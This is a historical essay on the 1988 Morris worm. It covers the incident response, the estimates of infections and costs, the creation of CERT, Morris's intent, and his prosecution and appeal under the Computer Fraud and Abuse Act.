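Peter Yee sent the first public warning at 2:28 a.m. on Thursday, to a mailing list about the internet's protocols. Yee wrote "We are under attack", named five affected sites, described the mail attack and gave a telephone number at Berkeley. The chronology in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) lists this message exactly three hours earlier, at 11:28 p.m. on Wednesday, probably because somebody mistook a Pacific time for an Eastern one.

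At 3:34 a.m. Andy Sudduth at Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, sent an anonymous message to the same list. He warned that a virus might be loose on the internet and listed three steps to stop it: repair the finger daemon or turn it off, rebuild sendmail without its debugging mode, and turn off the daemon that ran commands for remote users who supplied a password. He ended by saying he hoped it was a hoax. His steps did not cover trusted logins. They did cover the finger daemon, whose flaw nobody fighting the worm had yet discovered, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, but almost nobody saw the message in time.

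Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted the first repair just before 6 a.m. He told administrators how to disable sendmail's debugging command and suggested renaming the compiler and the linker, the program that joins compiled code to a system's libraries. The worm needed both to build itself on a new host, so renaming them would stop it however it got in.

### Thursday: looking for the other way in

Spafford found the worm at Purdue at 7:30 a.m. The machines were too overloaded for him to read his mail, including Bostic's warning. He suspected a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. At 8:18 a.m. he forwarded the warning to more than 30 administrators, most of whom had heard nothing until then. The copy he sent to the University of Maryland arrived at 9 p.m.

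The sendmail repair alone did not keep the worm out. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does weapons research in California, had installed it on a VAX early that morning and reconnected the machine as a test, and the worm got in again. Purdue discovered the same thing in the afternoon, and Spafford posted a warning at 2:50 p.m. He writes that people at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the worm had other routes but had not publicised it. The first repair also had a fault that let an empty command line switch debugging on, which Bostic corrected at 11:12 a.m.

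The missing piece was the finger daemon, and several people worked it out separately:

- Edward Wang at Berkeley understood the attack by about 8 a.m. and mailed a colleague, who did not read the message for more than 12 hours.
- Mike Spitzer and Mike Rowan at Purdue found it at about 6 p.m. Spafford says a mail error kept their explanation from leaving Purdue.
- At MIT, Ron Hoffmann noticed at about the same time that the worm was running on a machine with a safe version of sendmail, under a user name that only the finger daemon used. Bill Sommerfeld guessed that the cause was a buffer overflow. He confirmed it with a harmless program that made the daemon send back the word "Bozo!", and the team told Berkeley by telephone.
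- Somebody at the University of Rochester posted a full description at about 7:30 p.m. This one got through.

Bostic's repair for the finger daemon followed at 10:18 p.m. (Spafford gives 7:19 p.m., which again looks like Pacific time.) It was garbled in transit, and many sites did not get a usable copy until Friday, more than a day after Sudduth's message.

Staff at Purdue had meanwhile found a much simpler way to block the worm. The worm built its program as a file named "sh" in a directory for temporary files. If an administrator had already created a directory named "sh" there, the worm could not create its file and the infection failed. The worm first deleted any existing file named "sh", but the command it used does not remove directories. The Purdue staff thought of the method at a 4 p.m. meeting, tested it repeatedly and posted it at 9:20 p.m.

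Administrators still needed to know whether the worm had damaged anything or left something behind to do so later. To find out, teams at MIT and Berkeley decompiled it, reconstructing a C program from its machine instructions. MIT finished at 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley at 9 a.m. The MIT team also ran the worm on an isolated test machine, but could not get it to start until they had decompiled enough to know what inputs it expected. Bostic posted a final set of repairs at about 5 p.m., along with joke fixes for bugs in the worm itself.

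Stoll, then a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, judged that the worm was mostly gone by 6 p.m. on Friday, but the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory caught a live copy half an hour after midnight, using a specially protected machine as bait. Network monitors recorded the last attempted infection in early December.

### Which defences worked?

Eichin and Rochlis list the defences that people tried, with their cost to users and their effect on the worm:

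| Defence | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect from the network | Often inconvenient, but simple | Very effective |
| Turn off mail | Inconvenient for local users and for sites that depended on the host to pass on mail | Ineffective |
| Disable debugging in sendmail | None for ordinary users | Effective only together with other repairs |
| Turn off the finger daemon | Annoying to users | Effective only together with other repairs |
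| Repair the finger daemon | None for users, but the administrator needed its source code | The same as turning it off |
| Require new passwords | Hard to organise, but a burden only on users with weak passwords | Effective together with other repairs |
| Rename the compiler and linker | Somewhat inconvenient | Effective |
| Create a directory named "sh" | None | Effective, although the host still spent time compiling the worm |
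| Set the worm's quit flag in advance | None | Almost none |

Repairing one route left the others open, so these repairs worked only as a set. Nobody outside Morris's circle had the full set until Thursday evening. Renaming the compiler or creating the directory worked at once because each blocked a step that every infection needed, whichever route it took. An administrator could use either method without knowing anything about the finger daemon.

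Bostic's message therefore contained the best practical advice before dawn on Thursday, and getting it to people was the harder problem. Neither method removed copies that were already running, so an administrator also had to kill those or restart the machine.

### Why turning off mail backfired

When administrators learned that the worm arrived by mail, many turned off their mail service. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm could still enter through the finger daemon or with a guessed password, and their sites no longer received instructions for removing it. Some of these machines passed on mail for other sites, which then missed the instructions too. At 3:10 a.m. Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab told users that mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

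This delayed Sudduth's message the most. It went from Harvard through a computer at Brown University to a large mail relay, which it reached at 3:47 a.m. on Thursday. The relay was off the network for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis write that the message waited there for 20 hours and took another six to reach MIT. The National Computer Security Center also gives a total of 26 hours.

The message's headers, which Eichin and Rochlis print, show a longer delay, a little over 50 hours in all. The next computer received the message at 11:23 p.m. Pacific time on Friday (2:23 a.m. Eastern on Saturday), and MIT received it at 5:59 a.m. The figures of 20 and six hours fit only if one ignores the change of date and the time zones. By Saturday morning both MIT and Berkeley had disassembled the worm, and Bostic had published fixes for all the flaws that Sudduth named.

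It is hard to say how much prompt delivery of the message would have helped. Readers would have learned about the finger daemon at least 14 hours before a description of the attack circulated. But the message was anonymous, had a false return address and gave no evidence. On Saturday, Sudduth admitted writing it and said he had not wanted to answer questions about how he knew.

Disconnecting completely protected a site but also cut it off from advice. Eichin and Rochlis argue that sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble hurt themselves and others, and that MIT and Berkeley could work together because both stayed connected throughout. GAO found that many sites left only one or two machines connected to exchange news and watch the worm.

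The experience of two national laboratories suggests that personal contacts mattered more than a network connection. Livermore disconnected early on Thursday but stayed in touch with Berkeley by telephone, and had repaired its machines and restarted its internal networks by 3 p.m. Los Alamos had no Unix expert on site. It received conflicting instructions, often through people with no technical background, and did not get a copy of the first repair until Thursday evening.

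### The military cuts its links

At 11:30 a.m. on Thursday the Defense Communications Agency, which ran Milnet, blocked the mail gateways between Milnet and Arpanet. They stayed closed until 11 a.m. on Friday. The block came too late to keep the worm out of Milnet, because the worm had infected a machine at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, a Milnet site, nearly 12 hours earlier.

The agency had little information of its own. Its monitoring centre first heard of the worm from outsiders early on Thursday. Staff watching the network saw nothing unusual, because the worm's traffic looked like ordinary activity between hosts. Closing the links kept military sites from getting advice by email from the universities, and the agency reopened them at the Army laboratory's request.

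### Should the code be public?

Once MIT and Berkeley had a C version of the worm, both kept it private. The MIT team thought that the worm's methods should be public, since administrators needed to understand them, but that the program itself was too dangerous to release. Anybody with the C version could add a destructive line or two and compile it, whereas writing a new worm from a description took real skill. Jerry Saltzer, a professor at MIT, argued that the code should be released eventually, and the team agreed that this might be possible once sites had had time to repair their systems.

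On 9 November Rich Kulawiec of Purdue offered other researchers a disassembly of the worm, a readable listing of its machine instructions. The National Computer Security Center telephoned several people at Purdue to have the listing removed. The dispute reached the university's president, and somebody deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought the centre was worried about the wrong thing, because any infected site could easily make such a listing, and the listing was much harder to turn back into a working worm than the C version. Rumours about released code then led some reporters to believe that a second outbreak had brought the network down.

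The distinction between the worm's methods and its code was not entirely clear. After the outbreak, someone posted a tool that repeated the worm's password attack, using the worm's word list. It was meant to help administrators find weak passwords on their own systems, but an intruder could have used it too.

### How many computers did it infect?

The best-known estimate of the worm's spread is 6,000 computers, or 10 per cent of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis were present when the figure originated on Thursday evening, as a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller. The officials said that the internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 hosts at MIT, a rate that was "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that 6,000 was 10 per cent of 60,000, while others said only that the worm had hit at least 6,000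 machines. Paul Graham, who was then at Harvard, later described the same calculation, in which somebody guessed that the worm had infected a tenth of a network of about 60,000 computers.

Only the 60,000 was based on a measurement, Lottor's survey of the network's directory. MIT had not counted its infections, and even if it had, the 10 per cent would have been a poor basis for extrapolation because sites differed so much. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attacks in 12 hours but had no vulnerable machines. At one centre of SRI International, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found that between a third and a half had the worm.

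GAO reports a lower estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 machines, from an unnamed Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet. The researcher was almost certainly Stoll, who told the meeting on 8 November that about 1,000 hosts already had the worm by around 4 a.m. on Thursday. His estimate has a better basis than the MIT guess because he asked people at other sites, but those who replied may not have been typical.

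A message from Stanford is hard to reconcile with the low end of his range. Paul Flaherty wrote that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, and mentioned about 2,500 computers. If 2,500 was the number of Unix machines, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections. But Flaherty wrote on Friday, only two days after the outbreak began, and may have been estimating.

In his account of the incident, Spafford estimated that the worm had infected less than 5 per cent of machines, or fewer than 3,000. In a later paper he put the share at 5 to 10 per cent, "based on some estimates". GAO says there was no official count because nobody was responsible for making one. A few thousand is a reasonable summary, but the evidence does not favour 6,000 over 2,000.

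### What did it cost?

The worm destroyed no data, so the harm was lost computing time and the hours people spent removing it. The same Harvard researcher told GAO that the total cost was between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure is too low, because GAO also gives estimates of $72,500 from NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 from Livermore, which total $172,500. When it upheld Morris's conviction, the Second Circuit put the cost per installation at between $200 and more than $53,000.

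A slide from the November meeting, probably Stoll's, gives a middle estimate of $2 million, based on 10,000 people each losing two days. That works out to $100 per person per day. The total is plausible, but the number of people and the days lost are both round guesses.

The time a site spent on the worm also did not depend much on how many of its machines were infected. The Army laboratory estimated that it spent 500 working hours on the incident, although the worm attacked only one or two of its hosts. The computer science laboratory at SRI, which had a small infection, estimated that it spent about three hours. Much of the work at careful sites went into confirming that nothing was wrong, and almost every site lost time to reporters. Multiplying a cost per machine by a number of machines therefore does not give a reliable total.

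All the figures for the whole network, both for infected machines and for cost, are estimates. People did count some things locally, such as the attacks recorded in a log or the infected machines in a building. The cost figures from individual sites are also estimates, but the people who made them knew roughly how long their staff had worked.

The length of the disruption is also in dispute. Spafford writes that the worm disrupted normal work and connections for many days. Most machines were back on the internet by 8 November, but a few sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks because they doubted its security. Metzger (1998), in *10th anniversary of the Internet Worm*, replies to someone who remembered the network as useless for days. Metzger recalls that Bellcore, the telephone companies' research laboratory, shut down most of its network on Thursday morning and had most of it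 running again that evening. Both accounts can be right, since the worm itself was a problem for a day or two and the caution that followed lasted longer.

### A meeting and a response team

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center brought together more than 75 people from universities, government and industry to review the outbreak. They concluded that the Unix "old boy network" had analysed and removed the worm with little help from the government. Their 11 recommendations included a 24-hour coordination centre, a team of specialists on call, and a bank of telephone lines with recorded instructions, because the repairs had been sent over the same network as the worm. They also wanted a way to check that a repair was genuine.

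The MIT team had run into this last problem at 5:45 on Friday morning, when they called Berkeley to exchange code. They had trouble convincing the person who answered that they were not the worm's author trying to trick him. They offered an MIT number that he could look up in the network's directory and call back, but he never called. Anyone who installed a fix from a stranger took a similar risk, because a fake fix could have opened a new security hole.

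Eichin and Rochlis attended the meeting and wrote that nobody could object to the recommendations, but they doubted that these would be effective. They also noted that no computer manufacturers had come. GAO later heard that several vendors had still not supplied repairs for sendmail and the finger daemon more than a month after the outbreak. Officials at one large company explained that it sold three or four types of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so a single repair required about 12 different patches, and the company had to check that none of them created a new flaw.

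According to Spafford, it took a second incident after the meeting to bring about a response centre. On 29 November an intruder broke into a Milnet machine through a known flaw in a file-transfer program. The military cut its links with Arpanet again, and the Defense Communications Agency added to the confusion by calling the disconnection a test. The Defense Department's research agency then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

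CERT was meant to be the central contact point for emergencies on Arpanet and Milnet, with volunteer experts to advise it. It had no duty to help the other networks on the internet, and its staff hoped those networks would set up their own teams. GAO thought this left a gap. In June 1989 it recommended that the president's science adviser coordinate a group of the agencies that funded the networks, to set security policy for the whole internet.

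Other teams did appear, and then had to learn to rely on one another. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) traces this process through documents and interviews with 17 early leaders in the United States, Europe and Asia. At first the teams were a small community whose members knew each other. As the internet grew in the 1990s, companies and consultants entered the field, and established teams could not easily tell which newcomers to trust with details of an attack. In 1999 two leaders in the field called for a global system based on agreed procedures to replace one that depended on personal trust.

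That system had three main parts: forums where teams could meet, training and accreditation, and shared methods for exchanging data. Slayton and Clarke's account runs from the worm to the early 2000s, when these parts had more or less settled, so building trust between the teams took about 15 years. Some arrangements still covered only one region because they had grown out of personal ties and regional institutions. Slayton and Clarke argue that written standards were not enough unless each team also trusted the people who applied them.

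The work had changed too. In 1988 almost everything had depended on a few experts who could reverse-engineer a program overnight, but a guide for new teams in the late 1990s rated the ability to follow procedures well above technical experience.

### What had changed by 2003?

In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), written for the worm's fifteenth anniversary, Spafford compared the internet of 2003 with that of 1988. He found that misplaced trust between machines, buffer overflows and unsafe default settings, all of which the worm had exploited, were still common. More than a quarter of newly reported flaws were buffer overflows. Vendors still shipped systems with unneeded services switched on because customers found the software hard to configure. Sun had shipped sendmail with debugging enabled for a similar reason.

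He thought the internet had become more vulnerable in some respects. The variety of operating systems had held the Morris worm to at most 10 per cent of hosts, but by 2003 a much larger share of machines ran the same software. Most people who ran computers in 1988 had some professional training, while most in 2003 had little or none.

Spafford's evidence is less bleak than his title. He notes that by 2003 every modern version of Unix kept its scrambled passwords in a shadow file, unlike the versions the worm attacked. Vendors had closed that hole for everybody, whereas preventing buffer overflows still relied on each programmer to avoid convenient routines that were part of the standard C library.

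Spafford was also disappointed in CERT. It publicly announced flaws weeks or months after they had appeared on mailing lists, if at all, and it seemed to have played little part in fighting several recent outbreaks. He thought that many people working together in different places, as they had in 1988, were more effective than a single centre. The worm's history supports him on speed, since small groups at several universities found the finger flaw within hours. But most of those discoveries never reached the people who needed them, and CERT had been set up to pass on such news.

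He worried most about communication. In 1988, people lost access to colleagues' phone numbers when their computers went down. By 2003, they increasingly relied on internet calls and on mobile phones, which had failed under heavy load during the attacks of 11 September 2001. A worm that disabled network equipment or power stations could therefore cut off the people trying to stop it more completely than the Morris worm had.

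## Was it an accident, and why was Morris convicted?

Morris released the worm on purpose and wanted it to spread, but he almost certainly did not want it to overload the computers it entered. The main dispute in court was whether that lack of intent gave him a defence.

### Signs of planning

According to the Second Circuit, Morris began work on the worm in October 1988 and talked with other graduate students at Cornell about network security and his ability to get past it. Trials of the mail attack appear in Cornell's logs from 19 October, two weeks before the release. A week after the trials began, Paul Graham, a friend at Harvard, emailed Morris to ask whether there was "any news on the brilliant project". *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that a Cornell commission found this message but could not reach Graham to ask what the project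 was.

The jury heard from Dawson Dean III, a classmate of Morris. *Classmate testifies he watched Morris develop `worm'* (Schaefer, 1990) quotes Dean as saying it was "pretty amazing" to watch Morris use the program to break into a computer at MIT. The break-in apparently happened five days before the release.

Morris launched the worm from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. *The Computer Jam*, a press account from the following week, describes him sitting at a terminal in Ithaca, where Cornell is, and logging in to a machine at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. This was probably the public machine that Spafford lists as infected at 6 p.m., which had notorious security holes that let anonymous outsiders put files on it. The FBI's history of the case, which MuckRock has copied, describes the login as hacking, though it may not have taken much skill on a machine that open.

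Whoever launched the worm had to supply a complicated set of starting values, so Spafford and others who had read the code thought it unlikely that it had been started by accident. They also noticed that Morris had given himself no way to halt the worm, such as an expiry date or a command to shut down every copy.

Within weeks of the outbreak, Spafford's 1988 analysis concluded that the author had deliberately built the worm to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop. Spafford allowed only that the author might have released it too early. The FBI later decrypted files from Morris's computer account, and Spafford writes that comments in the worm's source code left little doubt that Morris had wanted it to spread and escape notice.

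Hiding the worm does not prove that Morris meant harm, because somebody who wanted to show that a program could run unnoticed on thousands of machines would have hidden it just as carefully. But the same measures made the worm harder to remove once it had gone wrong, and Morris chose them knowing that other people would want to remove it.

### Signs of a mistake

The best evidence that Morris did not want the overload is that he tried to limit the worm's growth. Spafford thought that an author who included such a limit had probably misunderstood how the worm would multiply, since an indifferent author would not have bothered. But he also noted that the shuffled target lists and the delay before extra copies quit suggest that Morris accepted a few copies per host for a short time, because they helped the worm spread, but did not expect dozens.

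Morris's tests would not have revealed the problem, which arose when thousands of copies repeatedly reinfected one another's hosts. A test of the mail attack shows only whether one computer can break into another. Spafford acknowledged that it would have been hard to test more than the separate parts of the program.

The lack of destructive code also favours Morris, who could easily have added some. Spafford gave this a good deal of weight, but noted that Morris might have released the worm early, before adding something he had planned. He also noted that an attacker could have sent a harmless version to most of the internet and a harmful one to a few chosen targets. Spafford thought this highly unlikely, but nobody had compared copies from different sites to rule it out.

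When Morris saw what was happening, he telephoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard, which led to the anonymous warning. Seeley quotes an "I'm sorry" that Sudduth passed on for the worm's author. The apology came after the worm had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence of what Morris had planned, but his call for help is consistent with surprise at the result. However, the Cornell commission found that Morris had made only minimal efforts to stop the worm, according to the Los Angeles Times. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT were up all night fighting it, and he could have warned them at once by telephone.

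### What was it for?

At trial Morris maintained that his intentions had been benign. The Second Circuit accepted that he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. Two of his college friends told the New York Times that he wanted to prove he could get past the network's defences. According to the Computer History Museum's *Robert T. Morris*, he apologised in 2008 and said he had been trying to estimate the size of the internet. But PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* found no sign that he had spoken publicly about the worm since the trial.

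The worm's broken reporting routine gives the museum's explanation some support. The worm tried to report only about one time in fifteen. If the routine had worked, a program at Berkeley could have recorded the senders' addresses and multiplied their number by 15 to roughly estimate the number of infections. But nobody ever found such a program, and the result would have been a poor estimate of the whole network's size because the worm ran on only two types of machine.

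Morris's motive remains uncertain, but this matters less because under all three explanations he wanted a worm that spread widely and did no damage.

### The Cornell commission

Cornell's provost appointed a commission to investigate. M. Stuart Lynn, the university's vice-president for information technologies, chaired it, and the other members were two computer scientists, a physicist, a law professor and a university lawyer. They studied Morris's computer files and telephone records and interviewed people at Cornell and Harvard. Morris declined to speak to them on his lawyer's advice. The provost held back their report for six weeks at the request of the prosecutors and the defence, and released it in early April 1989.

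The commission concluded that Morris had acted alone. It called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and found that he had shown "reckless disregard" of them.

The commission rejected the idea that Morris had done the network a favour. People already knew that Unix had many security flaws and that worms were dangerous, so he had revealed nothing important. Any gain in public awareness was a by-product of the press coverage, and it did not excuse him, just as making the neighbours more careful does not excuse a burglar. The commission also thought that researchers benefited from being able to trust one another, and that they would lose more from a breach of that trust than they could gain from better security.

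The commission said the act seemed out of character, because Morris had worked to improve computer security at Harvard and elsewhere. It did not blame him for failing to report the flaws he had found, since neither his teachers nor his fellow students had given clear guidance about whether to report them.

In criminal law, a "reckless" person knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway, whereas a negligent person should have known about it but did not. The commission was not applying a criminal statute, and part of its description sounds more like negligence. It suggested that Morris might have been a hacker absorbed in his creation and "unharnessed by considerations of explicit purpose or potential effect". Somebody who never thinks about a program's effects is not knowingly taking a risk.

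The reinfection check is better evidence of recklessness than anything in that description. According to the Second Circuit, Morris wrote the check because he knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it. He then weakened it with the one-in-seven rule without knowing how often copies would return to the same host. So the check is evidence that he foresaw the overload but didn't want it. His defenders could answer that someone who takes a precaution he believes is adequate is careless, not reckless. Whether that describes Morris depends on how confident he was in his estimate of the reinfection rate, and no public evidence settles that.

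### Which part was the accident?

Morris intended the worm to copy itself and, broadly, intended where it went. He designed it to enter computers where he had no account, and he set no limit on where it could spread, so it could not have crossed one by mistake. He may not have cared whether it reached an Air Force base in particular, but he did nothing to keep it out of one.

The worm's speed and the number of copies on each host were accidental. The FBI's history describes a program meant to spread "slowly and secretly", but it spread quickly and conspicuously. Nearly all the harm came from the faulty check for existing copies. If the check had worked, thousands of computers would still have been running a stranger's program that guessed their users' passwords, but their owners might not have noticed for weeks.

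### Eight months to an indictment

The Los Angeles Times' *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case* describes how prosecutors were at first unsure which crime Morris had committed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act included a misdemeanour, or minor offence, that would have been easier to prove, but one prosecutor said nobody would bring a complicated, month-long case for a misdemeanour. The Act also included two felonies that might apply, each with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. One required intent to defraud, and the other covered people who intentionally used a federal computer without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $1,000 by damaging information. A Justice Department lawyer thought criminal intent would be harder to prove if Morris had tried to stop the worm.

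In The Harvard Crimson's *`Virus' Inquiry Hears Vital Harvard Testimony* (1988), a Florida prosecutor suggested that a person who intends only to enter a system might still be responsible for the damage that results. He said that growth beyond the author's expectations "does not necessarily negate his guilt". The courts eventually reached a similar conclusion.

A federal grand jury in Syracuse, New York, indicted Morris in July 1989 on one felony count. Markoff (1989), in *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network*, reports that the case had stalled while Justice Department officials argued over whether they could prove it. Many of them apparently believed they had to show that Morris intended to cripple the network. The local US attorney, Frederick Scullin, had considered letting him plead guilty to a misdemeanour, but officials in Washington wanted to send a clear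 signal about computer crime. The department said publicly that it had needed the time to develop evidence.

The indictment named four places that Morris had entered without authorisation: NASA's Ames Research Center, Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, Berkeley and Purdue.

### Trial and sentence

The trial took place in Syracuse in January 1990, before Judge Howard Munson. Morris did not deny writing and releasing the worm. His lawyers argued that he had not intended any damage, but Munson ruled that the prosecution had to prove only that he had intended the access. The lawyers also argued that the losses fell below the legal threshold. This argument was weak, because the threshold was $1,000 in total for all the victims over a year, and some sites had each spent tens of thousands of dollars. The jury found Morris guilty on 22 January.

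On 4 May Munson put Morris on probation for three years, fined him $10,050, and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service and to pay for his own supervision. (Spafford's 2003 paper gives the fine as $10,500, but this looks like a slip, since his *Internet Worm* (1994) gives $10,050.) Morris did not go to prison or have to compensate the sites he had disrupted.

Computer Underground Digest's *Observation of Robert Morris Sentencing* (1990) is an eyewitness account by Lawrence Kestenbaum, a lawyer who was then a graduate student at Cornell. Most of the argument that day concerned the federal sentencing guidelines, which limit a judge's discretion by assigning a range of sentences to each type of crime. The official who prepared the pre-sentence report had classed the offence as fraud and deceit and added points for special skills, resulting in a guideline sentence of just under two years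 in prison. Morris's lawyer, Thomas Guidoboni, replied that his client had not deceived anyone for gain, and that destruction of property, which carried a lower sentence, was a closer match. Judge Munson went further than Guidoboni had asked, holding that none of the guidelines applied to the case or even resembled it, which left him free to choose the sentence.

According to a 1990 Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, prosecutors had asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Kestenbaum heard a much milder request in court, where the prosecutor accepted that the judge might want to depart from the sentencing guidelines and said he hoped for some jail time.

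Markoff found that some computer scientists wanted to make an example of Morris, while others thought he had done the country a service by exposing lax security. The Cornell commission took no poll, but had the impression that most people in the field favoured some punishment, though not one that would ruin his career.

Kestenbaum thought the people demanding prison had little idea how well Morris compared with the usual defendant, who might have earlier convictions or a history of violence. Judges largely consider what a defendant will do next, and Morris was unlikely to release another worm. The case for a harsher penalty rested more on deterring others, since anyone considering something similar could now expect probation.

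Spafford rejected the extreme positions on both sides. He considered the sentence consistent with the commission's advice and saw a danger in overreacting to an incident that had disrupted less than a tenth of an insecure network for a few days. But he also thought that excusing vandals who claimed to mean no harm would encourage more of them. He had no sympathy for blaming the victims, because many sites had neither the source code nor the staff to repair their own systems, and he compared it to blaming an arson victim for not living in a fireproof metal house. By 2003 his view of Morris had softened. In 1988 he had wondered about the psychology of anyone who would release such a program, but he now gave Morris credit for never exploiting his notoriety and thought that Morris's later conduct tended to support his claim of benign intent.

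Cornell suspended Morris and later refused to readmit him, so he worked as a programmer and helped found an internet commerce company before finishing his doctorate at Harvard in 1999. Besides his post at MIT, he became a partner at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups.

### Did Morris have to intend the damage?

Morris appealed, and the Second Circuit upheld his conviction in March 1991. The provision he had broken applied to anyone who did all of the following:

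1. intentionally accessed a "Federal interest computer" without authorisation;
2. by doing so altered, damaged or destroyed information in it, or prevented its authorised use;
3. thereby caused others a total loss of $1,000 or more within a year.

The term "federal interest computer" covered certain government and bank machines, as well as any computer used in an offence that involved machines in more than one state, so university computers could qualify.

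The word "intentionally" appeared only once, before "accesses". Morris argued that it also applied to the damage, while the prosecution argued that it applied only to the access, pointing to the comma between the two parts of the sentence.

The appeal judges did not think a comma could settle the matter, because courts had sometimes applied such a word to later phrases whatever the punctuation. Munson had found the text clear enough to need no further inquiry. The Second Circuit did not, so it turned to the law's history and reached the same result.

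The version of the offence that Congress passed in 1984 used the word "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the harm. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", which it used only for the access. The judges inferred that Congress had meant to require intent for the access but not for the harm.

The judges also considered why Congress had chosen the stricter word "intentionally" over "knowingly". A Senate committee had worried that "knowingly" might catch a person who stumbled into somebody else's files by accident. Requiring intentional access was enough to address that worry. The committee was not trying to protect a person who broke in deliberately and then caused more damage than expected.

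Other offences in the same law mentioned a state of mind twice, and the prosecution took this as a sign that Congress repeated the requirement whenever it wanted it to apply twice. Morris replied that those offences used two different standards, such as knowing access and an intent to injure the United States, so Congress had to state both. Where Congress wanted one standard throughout, he argued, a single mention was enough. The court called this plausible but rejected it because Congress had used the same word in both places in the 1984 version of the law.

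In reply, Morris also cited the committee reports. The Senate report described the new offence as a way to punish people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data. The House report called it a "malicious damage" felony, and a member of the committee repeated the phrase in debate. The court considered these passages isolated and held that the wording, structure and purpose of the law outweighed them.

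This is the least convincing part of the opinion. "Malicious damage" is an odd name for a crime that a person can commit without intending damage, and two committees described the offence in similar terms. Congress might also have deleted the second "knowingly" just to shorten the sentence. Under the traditional American rule of lenity, courts should resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judges had conceded that the text was not clear on its own, but they did not discuss this rule.

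On the other hand, the law made sense as the court read it. Trespassing on a federal government computer was already a misdemeanour under another provision, and causing a substantial loss made it a felony. Criminal law often punishes the same act more severely when the result is worse. The objection is that the increase in punishment was large, since an intruder who caused $1,000 of damage through a freak accident faced the same five-year maximum as one who set out to wreck the machine.

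### Was he "without authorization"?

Morris also argued that he had some right to be on the network. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone with such an account could send mail to other hosts and query their finger daemons. At worst, he said, he had exceeded his authorised access. The felony did not cover that, because it applied only to access "without authorization".

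The judges answered with what lawyers now call the intended-function test. Morris had not used sendmail or the finger daemon "in any way related to their intended function". He had not sent or read mail or looked up information about other users, but had exploited holes in both programs to enter computers he had no right to enter.

Morris also relied on the Senate report, which said the offence was aimed at "outsiders" with no right to use any federal interest computer. He had the right to use at least one. The court replied that Congress could aim a law mainly at one group without exempting everyone else. The same report gave the example of a Labor Department employee who uses the department's computers to break into one at the FBI. Under Morris's theory, the employee's permission to use one government computer would have protected them when they broke into any other.

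Morris also weakened his case by conceding that he might be guilty of the misdemeanour of trespassing on government computers. That offence also required access "without authorization", so if he had committed it, his access to the NASA and military machines must have been unauthorised for the felony too.

The intended-function test works well for the finger daemon, since nobody intended an overlong line of text to open a shell. It is harder to apply to sendmail, because the debugging mode did what its programmer had designed it to do. Eichin and Rochlis mention a rumour that he added the feature to get around security on a machine he was using for tests. A court applying the test here has to ask what the people who ran a given host wanted the feature for, and many of them had just left it available. Trusted logins are harder still, because that feature also worked as designed, but the worm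 misused it by posing as a trusted user.

The court admitted that some uses of mail or finger might fall in a "nebulous area", but it did not need the test to uphold the verdict. It quoted Munson's simpler reason. Morris might only have exceeded his authorisation when he first inserted the worm, but he had designed it to spread to computers where he had no account or permission, and to guess passwords to get in. This seems the stronger ground because it doesn't depend on what any program was for. An administrator who gives someone an account or runs a public mail service has not agreed to let strangers log in with guessed passwords.

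Morris also challenged the jury instructions. He wanted Munson to define "authorization" and to tell the jurors that they could convict only if Morris had no right to use any federal interest computer. The Second Circuit held that "authorization" was a common word that needed no definition, and that the other proposed instruction misstated the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### How Congress changed the offence

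Congress later wrote different states of mind into the law. In 1994 it separated intentional damage from reckless damage. In 1996 it added a lesser offence for intruders who cause damage without intending it or being reckless about it. After further changes, section 1030(a)(5) of the US criminal code now has three parts:

| Part | Conduct | State of mind about the damage | Maximum prison term for a typical first offence |
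|---|---|---|---|
| A | Knowingly transmitting a program, code or command | Intentional | 10 years if the harm is serious, otherwise 1 year |
| B | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years if the harm is serious, otherwise 1 year |
| C | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation | None required, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |

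Serious harm includes losses of at least $5,000, or damage to ten or more protected computers, in a year. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is a "protected computer". "Damage" includes making a system unavailable, so a program that overloads a machine can cause damage without deleting anything.

Part C still follows the Second Circuit's reading, so an intruder is responsible even for accidental damage. But accidental damage alone is now a misdemeanour, which addresses much of the objection that the old law treated a freak accident like deliberate sabotage.

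Morris would probably not be convicted under part A today, because the evidence suggests he did not want to disable anything. He would almost certainly be guilty under part C. The main dispute would be about part B, since the worm easily caused enough harm for the five-year maximum. To convict him of that felony, a jury would have to find that he knew his worm might overload other people's computers and released it anyway. Because of Munson's ruling, the jurors in 1990 did not have to decide this.

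## Have other programs spread further than their authors meant?

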